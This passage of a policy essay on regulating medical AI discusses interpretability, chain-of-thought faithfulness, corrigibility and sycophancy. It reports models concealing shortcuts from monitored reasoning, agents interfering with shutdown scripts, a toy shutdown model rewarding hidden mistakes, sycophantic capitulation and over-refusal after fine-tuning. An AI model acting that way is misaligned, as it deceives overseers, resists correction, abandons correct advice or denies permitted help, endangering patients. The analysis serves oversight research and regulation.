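Most product makers cannot analyze a model's internal workings. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, point out that most interpretability methods need direct access to a model's weights, while companies often keep the most powerful models closed. They also argue that clinicians need explanations tied to clinical features and policymakers need summaries of the whole system. An explanation that satisfies a regulator may therefore be useless to a clinician.

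### A test of internal signals in triage

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tested whether looking inside a model helps anyone correct its errors. They used 400 cases, half written by a physician and half taken from real messages about patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Physicians judged that 144 cases contained a hazard that required action. The model had to identify any hazard and recommend a response.

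The researchers tested two small models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Steerling-8B. Qwen is an ordinary general-purpose model, while Steerling passes its computation through 33,732 named medical concepts, which people can inspect and adjust. Qwen detected 65 of the 144 hazards (45 percent) and Steerling detected 51 (35 percent).

Next, they trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict the physicians' verdicts from Qwen's internal activity. Its AUROC was 0.982, which means that the probe scores a randomly chosen hazardous case higher than a randomly chosen harmless one 98 percent of the time. Basu and colleagues conclude that Qwen encoded nearly all the information it needed but failed to act on it.

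They then tried to use such signals to change the answers:

| Method | Model | Missed hazards corrected | Detected hazards lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Set hazard concepts to zero | Steerling | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Set random concepts to zero | Steerling | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Turn up 20 hazard features | Qwen | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Activation patching, high strength | Qwen | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
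| Truthfulness vector, high strength | Qwen | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Adjusting Steerling's hazard concepts worked no better than adjusting random ones, and both did more harm than good. The Steerling rows cover only cases written by the physician. For the third row, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's internal activity into separate features. They found 3,695 features associated with hazards, but strengthening the top 20 changed no verdicts. The last two methods shift the model's activity from the pattern typical of missed hazards towards the pattern typical of detected ones. At standard strength, each caused as many new misses as it corrected. The best result in the study still left 60 of Qwen's 79 missed hazards uncorrected.

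Basu and colleagues advise regulators to require empirical evidence that interpretability tools help people detect and correct errors, rather than assume that a transparent design is enough. They also want standards to distinguish understanding what a model represents from being able to use that understanding to fix the model.

The advice is good, but the evidence for a gap between what Qwen encoded and what it did is weaker than it looks. The reported gap of 53 percentage points comes from subtracting a detection rate of 45 percent from an AUROC of 98 percent, which is a different measure. The probe may also have detected writing style. The physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real messages, so a probe that could only tell the two kinds of text apart would reach an AUROC of about 83 percent. A probe on Qwen's first layer, where the model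 has hardly processed the text, already reached 96 percent.

The count of "missed" hazards is doubtful too. The researchers searched each answer for phrases such as "call your doctor", so they overlooked answers that gave the same advice in the third person. A refined search raised Qwen's detection rate from 45 to 73 percent. About half of the 79 errors they tried to correct were therefore probably not errors. The comparison also includes only hazardous cases, so it doesn't show how many false alarms the steering caused.

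Their suggestion to use a probe as a separate monitor seems more promising than steering. Suppose a monitor on the triage assistant flagged 95 percent of emergencies and 5 percent of other conversations. Of the day's 10,000 conversations, it would send a nurse 285 emergencies and 485 others, which may be a manageable workload for a group of hospitals. Narrowing the list to the assistant's own mistakes would be harder, because the internal signals separated missed hazards from detected ones with an AUROC of only 0.814.

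### Judging interpretability by what people do with it

In a position paper with no experiment of its own, Orgad and colleagues reach a similar standard from a more optimistic starting point. They call interpretability research actionable if it leads someone to make a decision outside the research that they would not have made otherwise. They also ask how precisely the research describes the action and how well it shows that the action works.

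They also object to researchers comparing interpretability methods only with one another. A method for steering a model should have to beat ordinary alternatives, such as rewriting the instructions or training the model further. In one benchmark they cite, those alternatives often performed better. For the triage assistant, this would mean comparing any internal repair with adding a line about emergencies to the product maker's instructions.

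Analyzing a model's internals can already help answer some specific questions. Orgad and colleagues cite work suggesting that activation patching can reveal when a model relies too heavily on a patient's demographic details in clinical predictions. A regulator could reasonably ask a developer to investigate that, but not to prove from the model's internals that no dangerous mechanism exists, because Orgad and colleagues describe such verification as largely unsolved, even for open models.

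### Whether written reasoning reflects what drove the answer

Clinicians and patients will rarely see internal analysis of a model, but they are much more likely to see its written reasoning, or chain of thought. Researchers call this reasoning faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) points out that a model can give a correct answer and a complete rationale even if the rationale did not cause the answer. Scoring the text with a checklist can't detect this, so a tester has to change something and observe the effect.

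*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial models on 100 medical exam questions, with an added line claiming that a particular wrong option was correct. ChatGPT-5 chose that option 74 percent of the time, Claude 4.1 Opus 80 percent and Gemini 2.5 Pro 85 percent. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in about half of these trials, while the other two models' explanations almost never did. Mentioning the hint did not make Claude less likely to follow it.

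*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) cites a paper arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint, for example when a model reaches the answer independently and treats the hint as confirmation. That explanation is hard to believe here, because the wrong hints cut accuracy by 65 to 74 percentage points. In clinical use, a doctor can give a similar hint by typing her suspected diagnosis into the question. The model may agree with her and then produce a rationale that looks like an independent opinion.

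In another test, the models had to quote the part of the question that each step of their reasoning relied on. When the researchers blanked out one quoted passage at a time, the answer changed in only about 10 percent of cases. Afolabi and colleagues see this as likely, though not definitive, evidence of unfaithfulness. I would give it less weight, because exam questions often contain several clues to the same diagnosis, so a sound answer should usually stay the same when one is removed.

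Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, edited the questions themselves. When they changed "acute mountain sickness" to "chronic mountain sickness" in one question, Llama-3.1-8B still reasoned about the acute form and gave the same answer. Across 11 open models, 72.9 percent of such edits changed neither the reasoning nor the answer. Two clinicians checked 197 edited questions and found the original answer still defensible in 98.5 percent of them, so the models were usually right to keep their answers. A doctor's explanation might also leave out a changed detail that makes no difference to the answer.

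The more damaging results are that corrupting the written reasoning did not change the models' accuracy and that asking for reasoning did not improve it. The open models were small and the questions mostly multiple-choice, so reasoning may matter more in larger models and harder cases.

These findings also affect the American exemption for decision-support software whose basis a professional can independently review. A product maker could present the model's written reasoning as that basis, but it may not be the real basis for the model's output. Guidelines and patient data that the professional can check are a safer basis.

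### What happens when training rewards good-looking reasoning

Google's experience suggests that it could backfire if regulators required a model's written reasoning to look careful and complete. During training, a model sometimes earns its reward through a shortcut that the developer did not intend. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report, examines a training run that put direct pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning.

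Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the report's figures. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less common in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26 percent more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. In a comparable run without that pressure, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant.

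This was one small run, unrelated to medicine and not part of any production model. But a health regulator that graded written reasoning would put similar pressure on developers. If a model was penalised for writing "the patient's message is unclear, so I will guess", training might teach it to omit the sentence but still guess. A rule should instead require developers to disclose whether they rewarded or penalised the content of the reasoning during training.

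Written reasoning may also become less informative. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report that OpenAI's Astra model would use a technique called "recurrent depth", which lets it work outside the usual sequential reasoning. A duty that depends on readable reasoning could quickly become outdated.

### The dispute over black-box medicine

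People disagree about whether clinicians should use a model at all if nobody can reliably explain its answers. One side holds that clinicians and patients are owed reasons. A doctor is responsible for her decisions and has to be able to defend them. A patient needs to know the reasons for a recommendation to weigh it against her own values or notice that it rests on a mistake about her. On this view, an opaque system undermines informed consent. Some proponents, such as the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, want models used for high-stakes decisions to be interpretable by design.

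Opponents of an interpretability requirement hold that validated performance is enough. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder although its mechanism is still uncertain. *When Is It Safe to Introduce an AI System Into Healthcare?* (Allen, Wilkinson and Savulescu, 2025) argues that interpretability may be impossible for large language models. It proposes judging a tool by the risk of introducing it, based on its technical robustness, its feasibility in the clinic, and its likely harms and benefits. A minimal-risk tool would need little more than monitoring, while a high-risk one would count as experimental and need much stricter oversight and evidence.

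Some critics argue that explanations can do harm. Basu and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, who called current explainability methods in health care a "false hope" because the explanations don't reliably indicate when a model is wrong. A clinician who finds a bad explanation convincing may trust a wrong answer more than she would have without the explanation.

The comparison with drugs is weak because a chatbot's answers can't be monitored in the same way. A doctor who prescribes lithium can measure its level in the blood and watch for known signs of poisoning, and these checks partly make up for not knowing how the drug works. "Validated performance" also requires a defined use, which a general chatbot lacks.

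Much of the disagreement about requiring interpretability is about what a model's reasons are for. If they are for catching errors, an experiment can show whether they work, and good performance may make them unnecessary. If patients are owed reasons as a matter of respect, neither good performance nor a rationale the model made up afterwards can replace them. A doctor can still explain the evidence for a treatment, its risks and the alternatives without knowing how the model reached its answer, but a patient using a chatbot alone has nobody to do that.

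### How explanations change clinicians' accuracy

In one of the larger experiments, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (JAMA, 2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues asked 457 American clinicians to diagnose written cases of acute respiratory failure. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0 percent of the time. Predictions from a standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points when they also saw an explanation that highlighted areas of the chest X-ray.

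The researchers also showed the clinicians predictions from a model they had deliberately biased. These predictions lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them, a difference that could easily be chance. So the explanations did little to protect clinicians from a bad model. The study's explanations were highlighted X-rays, which are unlike the text a language model writes, so the result may not carry over to language models. Still, it fits the broader evidence that Orgad and colleagues cite, which suggests that explanations do not reliably improve people's performance.

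Patients may find it even harder to judge an explanation. Afolabi and colleagues had five physicians and ten laypeople rate three models' answers to real health questions. The physicians saw clear differences between the models in accuracy and potential harm, while the laypeople rated all three favourably and about equally. The groups were small and answered different rating questions, but a developer that relied on patients' satisfaction with explanations would learn little about safety.

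### Two draft clauses

No test could show that a developer had breached a duty to "provide an interpretable model", because the duty doesn't specify who will use the explanation, for what decision, or with what result. Steerling's developer would have a strong claim to comply, since anyone with access can inspect the model's 33,732 concepts. Yet Steerling missed 65 percent of the hazards, and adjusting the relevant concepts worked no better than adjusting random ones. The developer of a chatbot that writes out five steps before each answer could also claim to comply.

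The alternative is to require proof that the explanation helps users judge the model's answers: "If a product maker relies on people to catch the model's errors, it shall test the explanation in a randomised trial with the intended users. Those who see the explanation shall catch more of the model's severe errors than those who see the same answers without it. The share of correct answers they reject shall rise by no more than 2 percentage points."

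The clause counts wrong and correct answers separately because overall accuracy can hide harm. Suppose a nurse reviews 100 answers, 10 of them wrong. Without explanations, she catches 5 of the wrong answers and rejects 2 correct ones, so she judges 93 answers correctly. With persuasive explanations, she catches only 3 wrong answers but rejects no correct ones. She still judges 93 correctly, but she now accepts 7 wrong answers instead of 5. The limit on rejected correct answers guards against explanations so alarming that she rejects everything.

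The trial would be affordable for a company that sells to hospitals. If explanations raise the share of errors that nurses catch from 50 to 60 percent, a trial with an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement needs about this many reviews of wrong answers in each group:

n = 7.84 × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.1² ≈ 385

One nurse's decisions tend to resemble each other, so the correction for repeated cases applies here too. With 20 wrong answers per nurse and a correlation of 0.1, the number needed in each group rises to about 1,120 reviews, or 56 nurses. The wrong answers should be the model's own, collected during earlier testing, because nurses may more easily recognize an explanation as wrong if it was written for a planted error. A third group that sees only a link to the relevant guideline would also be sensible. If the link works as well as the model's explanation, the product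 maker doesn't need the explanation.

The product maker should run this trial, since it designs what the nurse sees. The model developer would have to give the product maker what it needs to build a useful explanation, such as access to the model's probabilities and the disclosure about training on written reasoning. A developer that offers its own chatbot would have to run the trial with patients and measure what they decide to do next.

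A product maker could avoid the trial by not relying on human review, but it would then have to show that its product is safe even if no nurse catches its errors.

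## Requiring corrigibility: stopping, correcting and updating a released model

When a nurse catches an error in the triage assistant's advice, somebody has to be able to correct it. The European Parliament's draft and the WHO guidance both list "corrigibility", but the word has two meanings and neither text makes clear which one applies. In AI safety research, a corrigible system doesn't resist when people correct it or shut it down. Product regulators are more interested in whether a company can stop, repair, roll back or recall a product.

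A system can be corrigible in one sense but not the other. A developer can't recall a model stored on thousands of private computers, even though the model may never resist correction. A hospital can always cut off an agent that runs on the developer's servers, but the agent may have kept running after three instructions to stop before anyone does so.

### The shutdown problem

The research definition comes from *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015). Under this definition, a corrigible system at least tolerates its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and doesn't manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair its safety measures if they break, or at least to notify its programmers. It also preserves their ability to correct it, even when it creates other systems.

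Corrigibility is hard to achieve because a system that pursues a goal usually achieves less of it if somebody turns it off. Soares and colleagues studied a simple case in which an agent acts, its programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. The agent earns its normal score if nobody presses the button and a separate score for shutting down if somebody does. The programmers must decide how large to make the second score.

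Suppose an agent that manages hospital orders earns 10 points for finishing its work, and there is a 50 percent chance that someone will press the button. For 1 of those points, the agent can hide a mistake, which cuts the chance to 10 percent, or cause a false alarm, which raises it to 90 percent. Its expected scores are:

| Points for shutting down | Act normally | Hide a mistake | Cause an alarm |
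| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 6.0 | 8.3 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 30 | 20.0 | 11.1 | 27.9 |

An agent rewarded too little for shutting down does best by hiding its mistakes, and one rewarded too much does best by alarming people. Rewarding shutting down and continuing equally removes both incentives, but leaves the agent no reason to keep the shutdown button working. None of the proposals that Soares and colleagues examined met all their criteria. They also advised against simply penalising deception, because an agent that still gains from deceiving people would look for ways the penalty doesn't cover.

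This result doesn't predict that a triage chatbot will resist being shut down, since a language model answering questions isn't calculating a score like this one. Agents that carry out long tasks are a more realistic concern. In tests published since 2025, some leading models working on a computer task interfered with a script meant to shut them down, occasionally even when instructed to allow the shutdown. The tasks were artificial and unrelated to medicine. Developers' system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models, now often include tests of whether a model undermines oversight. A hospital also needs to know whether it can stop the model and how long that takes.

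### Five tests of control

| Requirement | What the tester does | Who should owe it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A clinician's override takes effect | Changes the advice, then checks what the patient sees for the rest of the conversation | Product maker |
| A halt works within a stated time | Uses the switch at a busy hour and times the last answer | Product maker, or the developer for its own chatbot |
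| An earlier version can be restored | Goes back to it and repeats part of the original test | Product maker, with the developer keeping the old model available |
| A known error can be fixed without breaking other behaviour | Tests the error, similar cases that were right before, and the original baseline | Whoever makes the fix |
| An agent stops mid-task when told | Sends the stop at every step and inspects what the agent leaves behind | Product maker, with evidence from the developer on the bare model |

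A model may follow an override at first and later revert to its earlier advice. Suppose a nurse changes a patient's advice from "book an appointment" to "call an ambulance". The patient then types that she feels a bit better, and the model, rereading the conversation, suggests an appointment again. The safest design stores the nurse's decision in ordinary software that the model can't change. Tests of overrides should continue for several messages after the override.

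Halting the assistant can also hurt people. If it handles 10,000 conversations a day and each lasts six minutes, about 42 are open at any moment, and on average one of those patients has an emergency. A switch that only cuts the connection leaves that patient waiting for a reply. A clause could read: "Within 60 seconds of a halt, the model shall stop answering, and every patient in an open conversation shall receive the emergency number and a way to reach a nurse."

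Stopping an agent partway through a task can harm the patient. For example, an agent switching a patient from one blood thinner to another might cancel the old prescription, then obey an order to stop before it has ordered the new one, leaving the patient with neither drug. The tester therefore needs a list of acceptable end states for each task, written by clinicians. If a task has 12 steps, stopping it 25 times at each step takes 300 runs. If every run ends in an acceptable state, the failure rate for that task is below about 1 percent.

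The 2015 definition suggests further checks for agents. The stop should reach any agents that the first one has started. If the tester disables the stop channel, the agent should report the fault. Its account of what it did before the stop should match the log. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the FDA's proposed tests for agents include human checkpoints before irreversible actions, which would make it less critical for the stop to arrive in time.

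To return to an earlier version, the product maker has to restore the whole product. If it brings back last month's model but keeps this month's instructions and filter, patients get a combination that nobody has tested.

### Fixing one error without causing another

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) show in *When helpfulness backfires* that a successful repair can have side effects. They asked five models to explain, for example, why one drug was safer than another when both names referred to the same drug. GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini complied with all 50 requests, although earlier work had shown that the models could match the names.

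The researchers then trained two of the smaller models on 300 illogical requests paired with clear refusals. On 100 requests about cancer drugs that weren't in the training data, GPT-4o-mini's refusals rose from 12 to 100, and Llama3-8B's from 30 to 99. Scores on ten general and medical benchmarks barely changed. But when the researchers tried 20 reasonable requests, the trained GPT-4o-mini complied with only 15 and Llama3-8B with only 12.

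Chen and colleagues consider this a good balance, partly because the models explained their refusals. A regulator should be more concerned about a model that refuses a quarter or more of reasonable requests, though 20 requests are too few to estimate the rate precisely. The ten benchmarks also did not detect the problem. The test of a repair should include valid requests that closely resemble the error. If the model wrongly refused none of about 150 such requests, that would put the rate of wrongful refusals below 2 percent.

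A change that isn't meant to affect accuracy can also reduce it. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, published in Nature in 2026, examines this side effect. A developer that makes its chatbot friendlier should therefore repeat the medical tests, even if the chatbot's medical training hasn't changed.

Sometimes a product maker can correct a system's errors by changing the software around the model instead of the model itself. *Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models* (2026) describes a system that turned corrections to 299 questions into stored rules and approved queries. On 1,201 other questions, the accuracy of the values it derived rose from 84.6 to 92.6 percent. In a second run, the system learned from half of the clinical trials, and its accuracy on the other half rose from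 84.1 to 90.5 percent. Its selection of relevant trials didn't improve. The researchers simulated the corrections from reference answers, so corrections from real clinicians, who sometimes disagree or make mistakes, might help less. One advantage of stored rules is that people can read them and delete bad ones.

### When the correction is wrong

A model that accepts every correction will also accept wrong ones. Researchers call this sycophancy, where the model shifts towards what the user believes at the expense of accuracy. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) describes a man with leukaemia whose chatbot convinced him that he had a rare complication. He refused the treatment his oncologist recommended, and by the time he agreed to it, it was too late.

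Researchers tested nine models on 1,391 cases. Each model listed its five most likely diagnoses, and then a simulated patient insisted on a wrong one for three turns without reporting any new symptoms. On average, the models made the patient's belief their leading diagnosis 23.2 percent of the time, or 32.1 percent when the belief was close to the right answer. In those close cases, Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 10.7 percent of conversations and GPT-5.6 Luna in 15.7 percent. Some patients insisted on a disease the researchers had made up. Sonnet 5 never adopted it, but Gemma-3-27B did half the time.

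When patients voiced only mild doubt, without naming a disease, the leading diagnosis changed in 65.0 percent of conversations on average. Counting only the cases where the model adopts the user's belief therefore misses many changed diagnoses. With close beliefs, Luna changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5 percent of conversations, usually to a third disease that neither it nor the patient had first favoured. Part of this is ordinary inconsistency, since Luna also dropped 19.5 percent of its most confident diagnoses after a neutral question. Manoranjan and colleagues also switched off the models' reasoning modes, so the rates may differ in products that use them. Reasoning might not help, though, because *Overalignment in Frontier LLMs* (2026) found that models can use it to justify a wrong suggestion when the user claims authority.

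A lower rate of changed answers isn't always better, though. A model that never changed its answer would score perfectly but be useless to a nurse who had spotted a real mistake. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) makes this point based on about 760,000 trials with eleven leading models. On arithmetic questions, one model recalculated under pressure and corrected itself, while another abandoned correct answers without showing any work. A single rate of changed answers would not distinguish between these two behaviors.

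The wording of a user's pushback also affects how often a model changes its answer. On moral questions, Huang and Zhang compared users who stated the opposite opinion with users who only challenged the answer. A model's rank under one kind of pressure was almost unrelated to its rank under the other. Compared with a control without pushback, GPT-5-mini changed its answers 38 percentage points more often when the user stated a fairly confident opinion, but only 5 points more often after a mild challenge. A developer that chooses the wording of the test could therefore make its model look better.

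Medical studies have also compared how often models abandon right and wrong answers when challenged, and the results are discouraging. *The Doctor Will Agree With You Now* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) challenged ten models four times in a row. On biomedical questions with a yes, no or maybe answer, GPT-5 gave up 88.4 percent of its correct answers but only 68.4 percent of its incorrect ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the only model more likely to abandon a wrong answer than a right one, and it abandoned most of both. These models are now old, and the fourth challenge was fairly hostile.

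Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Listening to Me!*, tested a different situation. After a model had rightly rejected all the answers on offer, they suggested either the correct answer or another wrong one. Some of the 17 models switched to correct and wrong suggestions at nearly the same rate, as high as 50 percent, so whether the suggestion was right made almost no difference. GPT-5.2 defended correct diagnoses fairly well. On one set of difficult published cases, its accuracy fell by only 2.3 percentage points when the wrong options were presented one at a time. But when none of the options was right, the share of cases in which it kept rejecting them to the end fell by 29.5 points.

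Models seem to do better when the conversation adds new facts. *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis* (2026) gave 11 models 1,035 cases piece by piece. The models changed wrong answers to right ones at up to 10.6 times the rate at which they changed right answers to wrong ones. A drafter could test whether a model responds differently to new evidence than to a user's insistence.

### Who may correct the model

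Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLMs Give In*, ran 1.2 million trials on five open-weight models. When a user made a false claim after a model had answered correctly, the model switched to the false claim 6.99 percent of the time. The odds of switching were 2.62 times as high if the user claimed to be a physician as for a layperson. Anyone can type "as a board-certified physician", and a chatbot can't check a medical licence.

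The rate of sycophancy depended even more on the question than on the model. A question unusually prone to sycophancy had about 16 times the odds of an average question, while an unusually sycophantic model had about 5.6 times the odds of an average model. Whoever picks the questions therefore largely determines the result, so the developer shouldn't pick them. GPT-OSS-120B's overall rate stayed below 1 percent, whether the false claim came in the first message or later. But *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering* (2026) found that even models as new as GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 occasionally gave way under pressure.

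The apparent conflict between correctability and accuracy mostly disappears if a rule separates control of the product from persuasion in the conversation. A logged-in nurse can override the assistant, and her decision determines what the patient is told even if the model's assessment differs. The model's original assessment stays on the record. Anyone who only types into the conversation, including a patient who says he is a doctor, should be able to change the model's answer only by supplying evidence. This rule also fits the 2015 definition, which covers deference to a system's programmers, not agreement with every user.

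Nurses make mistakes too, and wrongly lowering a case's urgency is more dangerous than wrongly raising it. A hospital could let one nurse raise the urgency of a case but require a second to confirm before anyone lowers it from an emergency.

For the conversation, a tester can give the model right and wrong corrections and calculate:

discrimination = share of right corrections accepted − share of wrong corrections accepted

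A model that accepts every correction scores zero, as does one that accepts none. One that accepts 95 percent of right corrections and 5 percent of wrong ones scores 90 points. A clause could set those two rates as limits: "On scenarios that the developer has not seen, the model shall accept at least 95 percent of corrections supported by new and decisive clinical findings, and no more than 5 percent of wrong corrections that come with no new findings." The tester should also ask the model to answer again without any pushback, as Huang and Zhang did, to measure how many answers change without it.

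The scorer needs a category for evasive answers. In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), which simulated emergency consultations, two physicians and a panel of AI judges agreed almost perfectly on whether the model had given in. But one physician classed 5.3 percent of the 95 conversations as avoidance and the other classed 10.5 percent, while the panel classed none that way. An evasive answer about chest pain doesn't exactly mislead a patient, but she still doesn't know that she should call an ambulance.

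### When the developer changes the model

All of these results describe one version of a model. A developer may replace or retire that version while an approved product still depends on it. Kishore and Navaneethan list silent supplier updates among the problems for which governance is still immature. Arnold & Porter reports that the FDA distinguishes between changes the device maker starts, changes that occur as the model itself evolves, and changes made by an outside developer. The agency is considering responses ranging from a note in the maker's own quality records to FDA authorisation before the change takes effect. It took comments on these ideas until 19 October 2026.

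The simplest protection is **version pinning**, in which the product maker asks for a particular dated version of the model and the developer keeps that version unchanged. Innolitics advises device makers to negotiate this now, along with notice of changes. However, a pinned model keeps its known faults and stops working when the developer switches it off.

A **notice period** covers the second problem if it is long enough for the product maker to test the replacement and get it authorised if necessary. One possible clause is: "The developer shall keep each version available and unchanged for at least 12 months after announcing its retirement, shall tell product makers promptly of any serious fault it finds in that version, and shall attach a version identifier to every answer." The clause needs an exception for urgent safety fixes, such as when a model starts recommending lethal doses. These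 fixes should not have to wait, but the developer should tell product makers the same day, because a fix may break something in their products.

Product makers can also watch for changes. In 2024, Innolitics asked the FDA whether repeating a performance test every night would be enough to catch an unannounced change by a cloud supplier. Innolitics has an interest in the answer, because it sells regulatory services to device makers and favours collecting much of the evidence after release rather than before. A nightly test is useful but slow. Suppose the triage company tests the assistant on 300 emergency cases a night, drawn at random from a large bank, and investigates whenever it misses eight or more. At the normal miss rate of 1 percent, this causes a false alarm about every 84 nights. If an unannounced update doubles the miss rate, the test takes about four nights on average to raise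 the alarm, during which the assistant misses about 12 extra emergencies among real patients. A version identifier would reveal the change with the first answer, provided the developer reports the version honestly.

**Re-testing against the original baseline** means repeating the tests that supported the product's approval. In the FDA's version, as Hall Render describes it, the maker would test the changed device on the same capabilities it had to demonstrate before marketing. In *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026), Lenz points out that existing quality rules for devices require new verification when a maker changes the design, but a generative product's performance may drift without any distinct change. Periodic tests would cover such drift, although Lenz thinks the FDA's ideas for controls after marketing may need new legal powers.

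### Why change control plans fit badly

A **change control plan** lets a maker agree on future changes with the regulator in advance. According to National Law Review's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025), the FDA published guidance on such plans for AI devices in December 2024 and a later version in August 2025. The American, Canadian and British regulators have agreed on five shared principles for these plans, according to Citeline's *FDA Publishes 5 PCCP Principles For ML Devices*.

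The plans suit narrow devices. The maker of a tool that reads retinal photographs might plan to retrain it every six months on new images from the same cameras. The maker knows what will change, what will stay the same and which test would show a problem.

The triage company knows none of this about its supplier's next model, and the developer may not have decided it yet. A new model may be trained on different data, follow a new policy on medical questions and use a different tone, and each of these changes can affect triage. Hall Render likewise notes that the plans cover changes a maker can define beforehand, and that changes to generative products are hard to specify fully.

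A plan could instead specify the tests without specifying the change. The maker would commit to replacing the model only with a later version from the same developer, and only if the whole product passed the original tests within agreed margins. That would be practical, but the tests would then have to catch problems that nobody had in mind when writing them. If the new model can do something that the old one couldn't, such as read photographs, the maker should have to block that function or make a new submission.

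### One update to the triage assistant

Suppose the developer announces version B on 1 March and says it will retire version A on 1 September. The triage company has pinned version A, so its patients notice nothing.

In March, the company tests both versions inside the complete product, with its own instructions, guidelines and filter. It wants an 80 percent chance of noticing if the miss rate doubles from 1 to 2 percent:

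n = 7.84 × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.98) / 0.01² ≈ 2,300 emergency cases

Version A misses 23 of the cases and version B misses 46. Version B gets 15 of the old misses right but adds 38 new ones, mostly heart attacks that patients describe as indigestion. The two totals alone would not have shown the company which cases changed.

In April, the company adds an instruction about indigestion and runs a fresh set of cases, since it can't fairly reuse the ones it has just learned from. Version B now misses 21, but it sends an extra 6 percent of ordinary patients to hospital, or about 580 people a day. The company softens the instruction and uses a third set. This time version A misses 22 and version B misses 24, and the rate of ordinary patients sent to hospital is back to normal. The three rounds have used up 6,900 emergency cases, which is a lot for a small firm.

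The company's change control plan requires the 95 percent interval for any increase in missed emergencies to stay below 1 percentage point. Version B passes because its interval extends to about 0.7 points. The company can record the change without a new submission, although the result is still compatible with about two more missed emergencies a day.

In June, version B runs in the background for two weeks on real conversations, including about 4,200 emergencies. Patients see only version A's advice. Nurses review the conversations in which version B recommended less urgent care than version A, because those are the ones where switching could hurt someone.

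In July, the company gives version B to 5 percent of patients. This group has about 15 emergencies a day, or 210 in two weeks. The assistant would miss about two of those at the old rate and four at double the rate, which is too few to show whether the rate has doubled. The trial can still reveal a gross failure, such as a filter that no longer works with the new model, and the company can then return these patients to version A within minutes.

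By August everyone has moved to version B. On 1 September version A becomes unavailable, and the company can no longer roll back to it. If version B then had a serious fault, the company would have to halt the assistant, so the hospitals need either a nurse line with enough staff to take the assistant's patients or a second model that the company has already tested.

### Weights that nobody can recall

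If the company had downloaded an open-weight model, it would have had no deadline in September. Ping and colleagues chose open-weight models partly because they could keep the same version through all their trials, whereas a model behind a commercial interface may change without notice. Published weights are therefore well suited to pinning a version or rolling back to an earlier one.

Developers can't recall an openly released model because they don't know who has copies. Even if they publish a corrected version, the faulty one still works, and people may have built other models from it. Microsoft (2023) asked EU negotiators to exempt foundation models that weren't commercially deployed from several of the Parliament's duties, including the paragraph that contained corrigibility. It argued that a single set of rules could create insurmountable barriers for open-source developers. Microsoft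 had a commercial interest in lighter rules, but these developers couldn't meet a literal duty to recall. The exemption is still flawed, because a hospital can use a non-commercial model with patients.

A regulator could replace recall with duties that a developer can carry out. It could require the developer to offer the model only through its own servers for a few months before publishing the weights, while the developer can still correct or withdraw the model. On publication, the developer would give each version a digital fingerprint, so that a hospital can tell which one it has, and open a list where health users register for warnings. If a serious fault emerged later, the developer would have to publish a warning with the affected fingerprints, notify everyone on the list and ask the sites hosting the weights to remove them.

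The recall would then apply to health products, whose makers are easier to find. A clause could read: "A product maker that uses published weights shall register for the developer's warnings. Within 24 hours of a warning about a severe fault, it shall halt the affected function or show that its product does not have the fault." The rule needs a fallback for developers that close down or lose interest, since a product may use their weights for years. The product maker would then have to look for faults itself or stop using the model.

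## Requiring safe outcomes: from benchmarks to evidence in patients

A triage assistant that gives consistent advice, explains it well and stops promptly on command can still miss too many heart attacks. The remaining requirement, safety, concerns what happens to patients. A drafter can require either a safe result or a careful procedure. To require a safe result, the drafter must decide which harms count, how many are tolerable and what to compare them with.

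### Requiring a result or a procedure

A process rule requires a company to take specific steps, such as having two physicians review every failed test. An outcome rule requires a result, such as missing no more than 2 emergencies in 100, and lets the company decide how to achieve it. Most existing duties on model developers are process rules. For example, California's frontier law requires developers to publish a risk framework but sets no limit on harm.

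Process rules are easier to follow and enforce because the company knows on release day whether it has done the reviews, and an inspector can check the records. Such rules also work for harms too rare to count in any affordable test. But a company can follow every step and still release a dangerous product, and steps written for today's models may be pointless for the next ones.

An outcome rule avoids both problems, but before release there are no outcomes to count. In practice, the rule has to specify what evidence would justify expecting the required outcome. It needs to set a test method, so that the company can't choose an easy test, and a limit the product must meet, so that the company can't release it despite a terrible score.

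### Which harms to count

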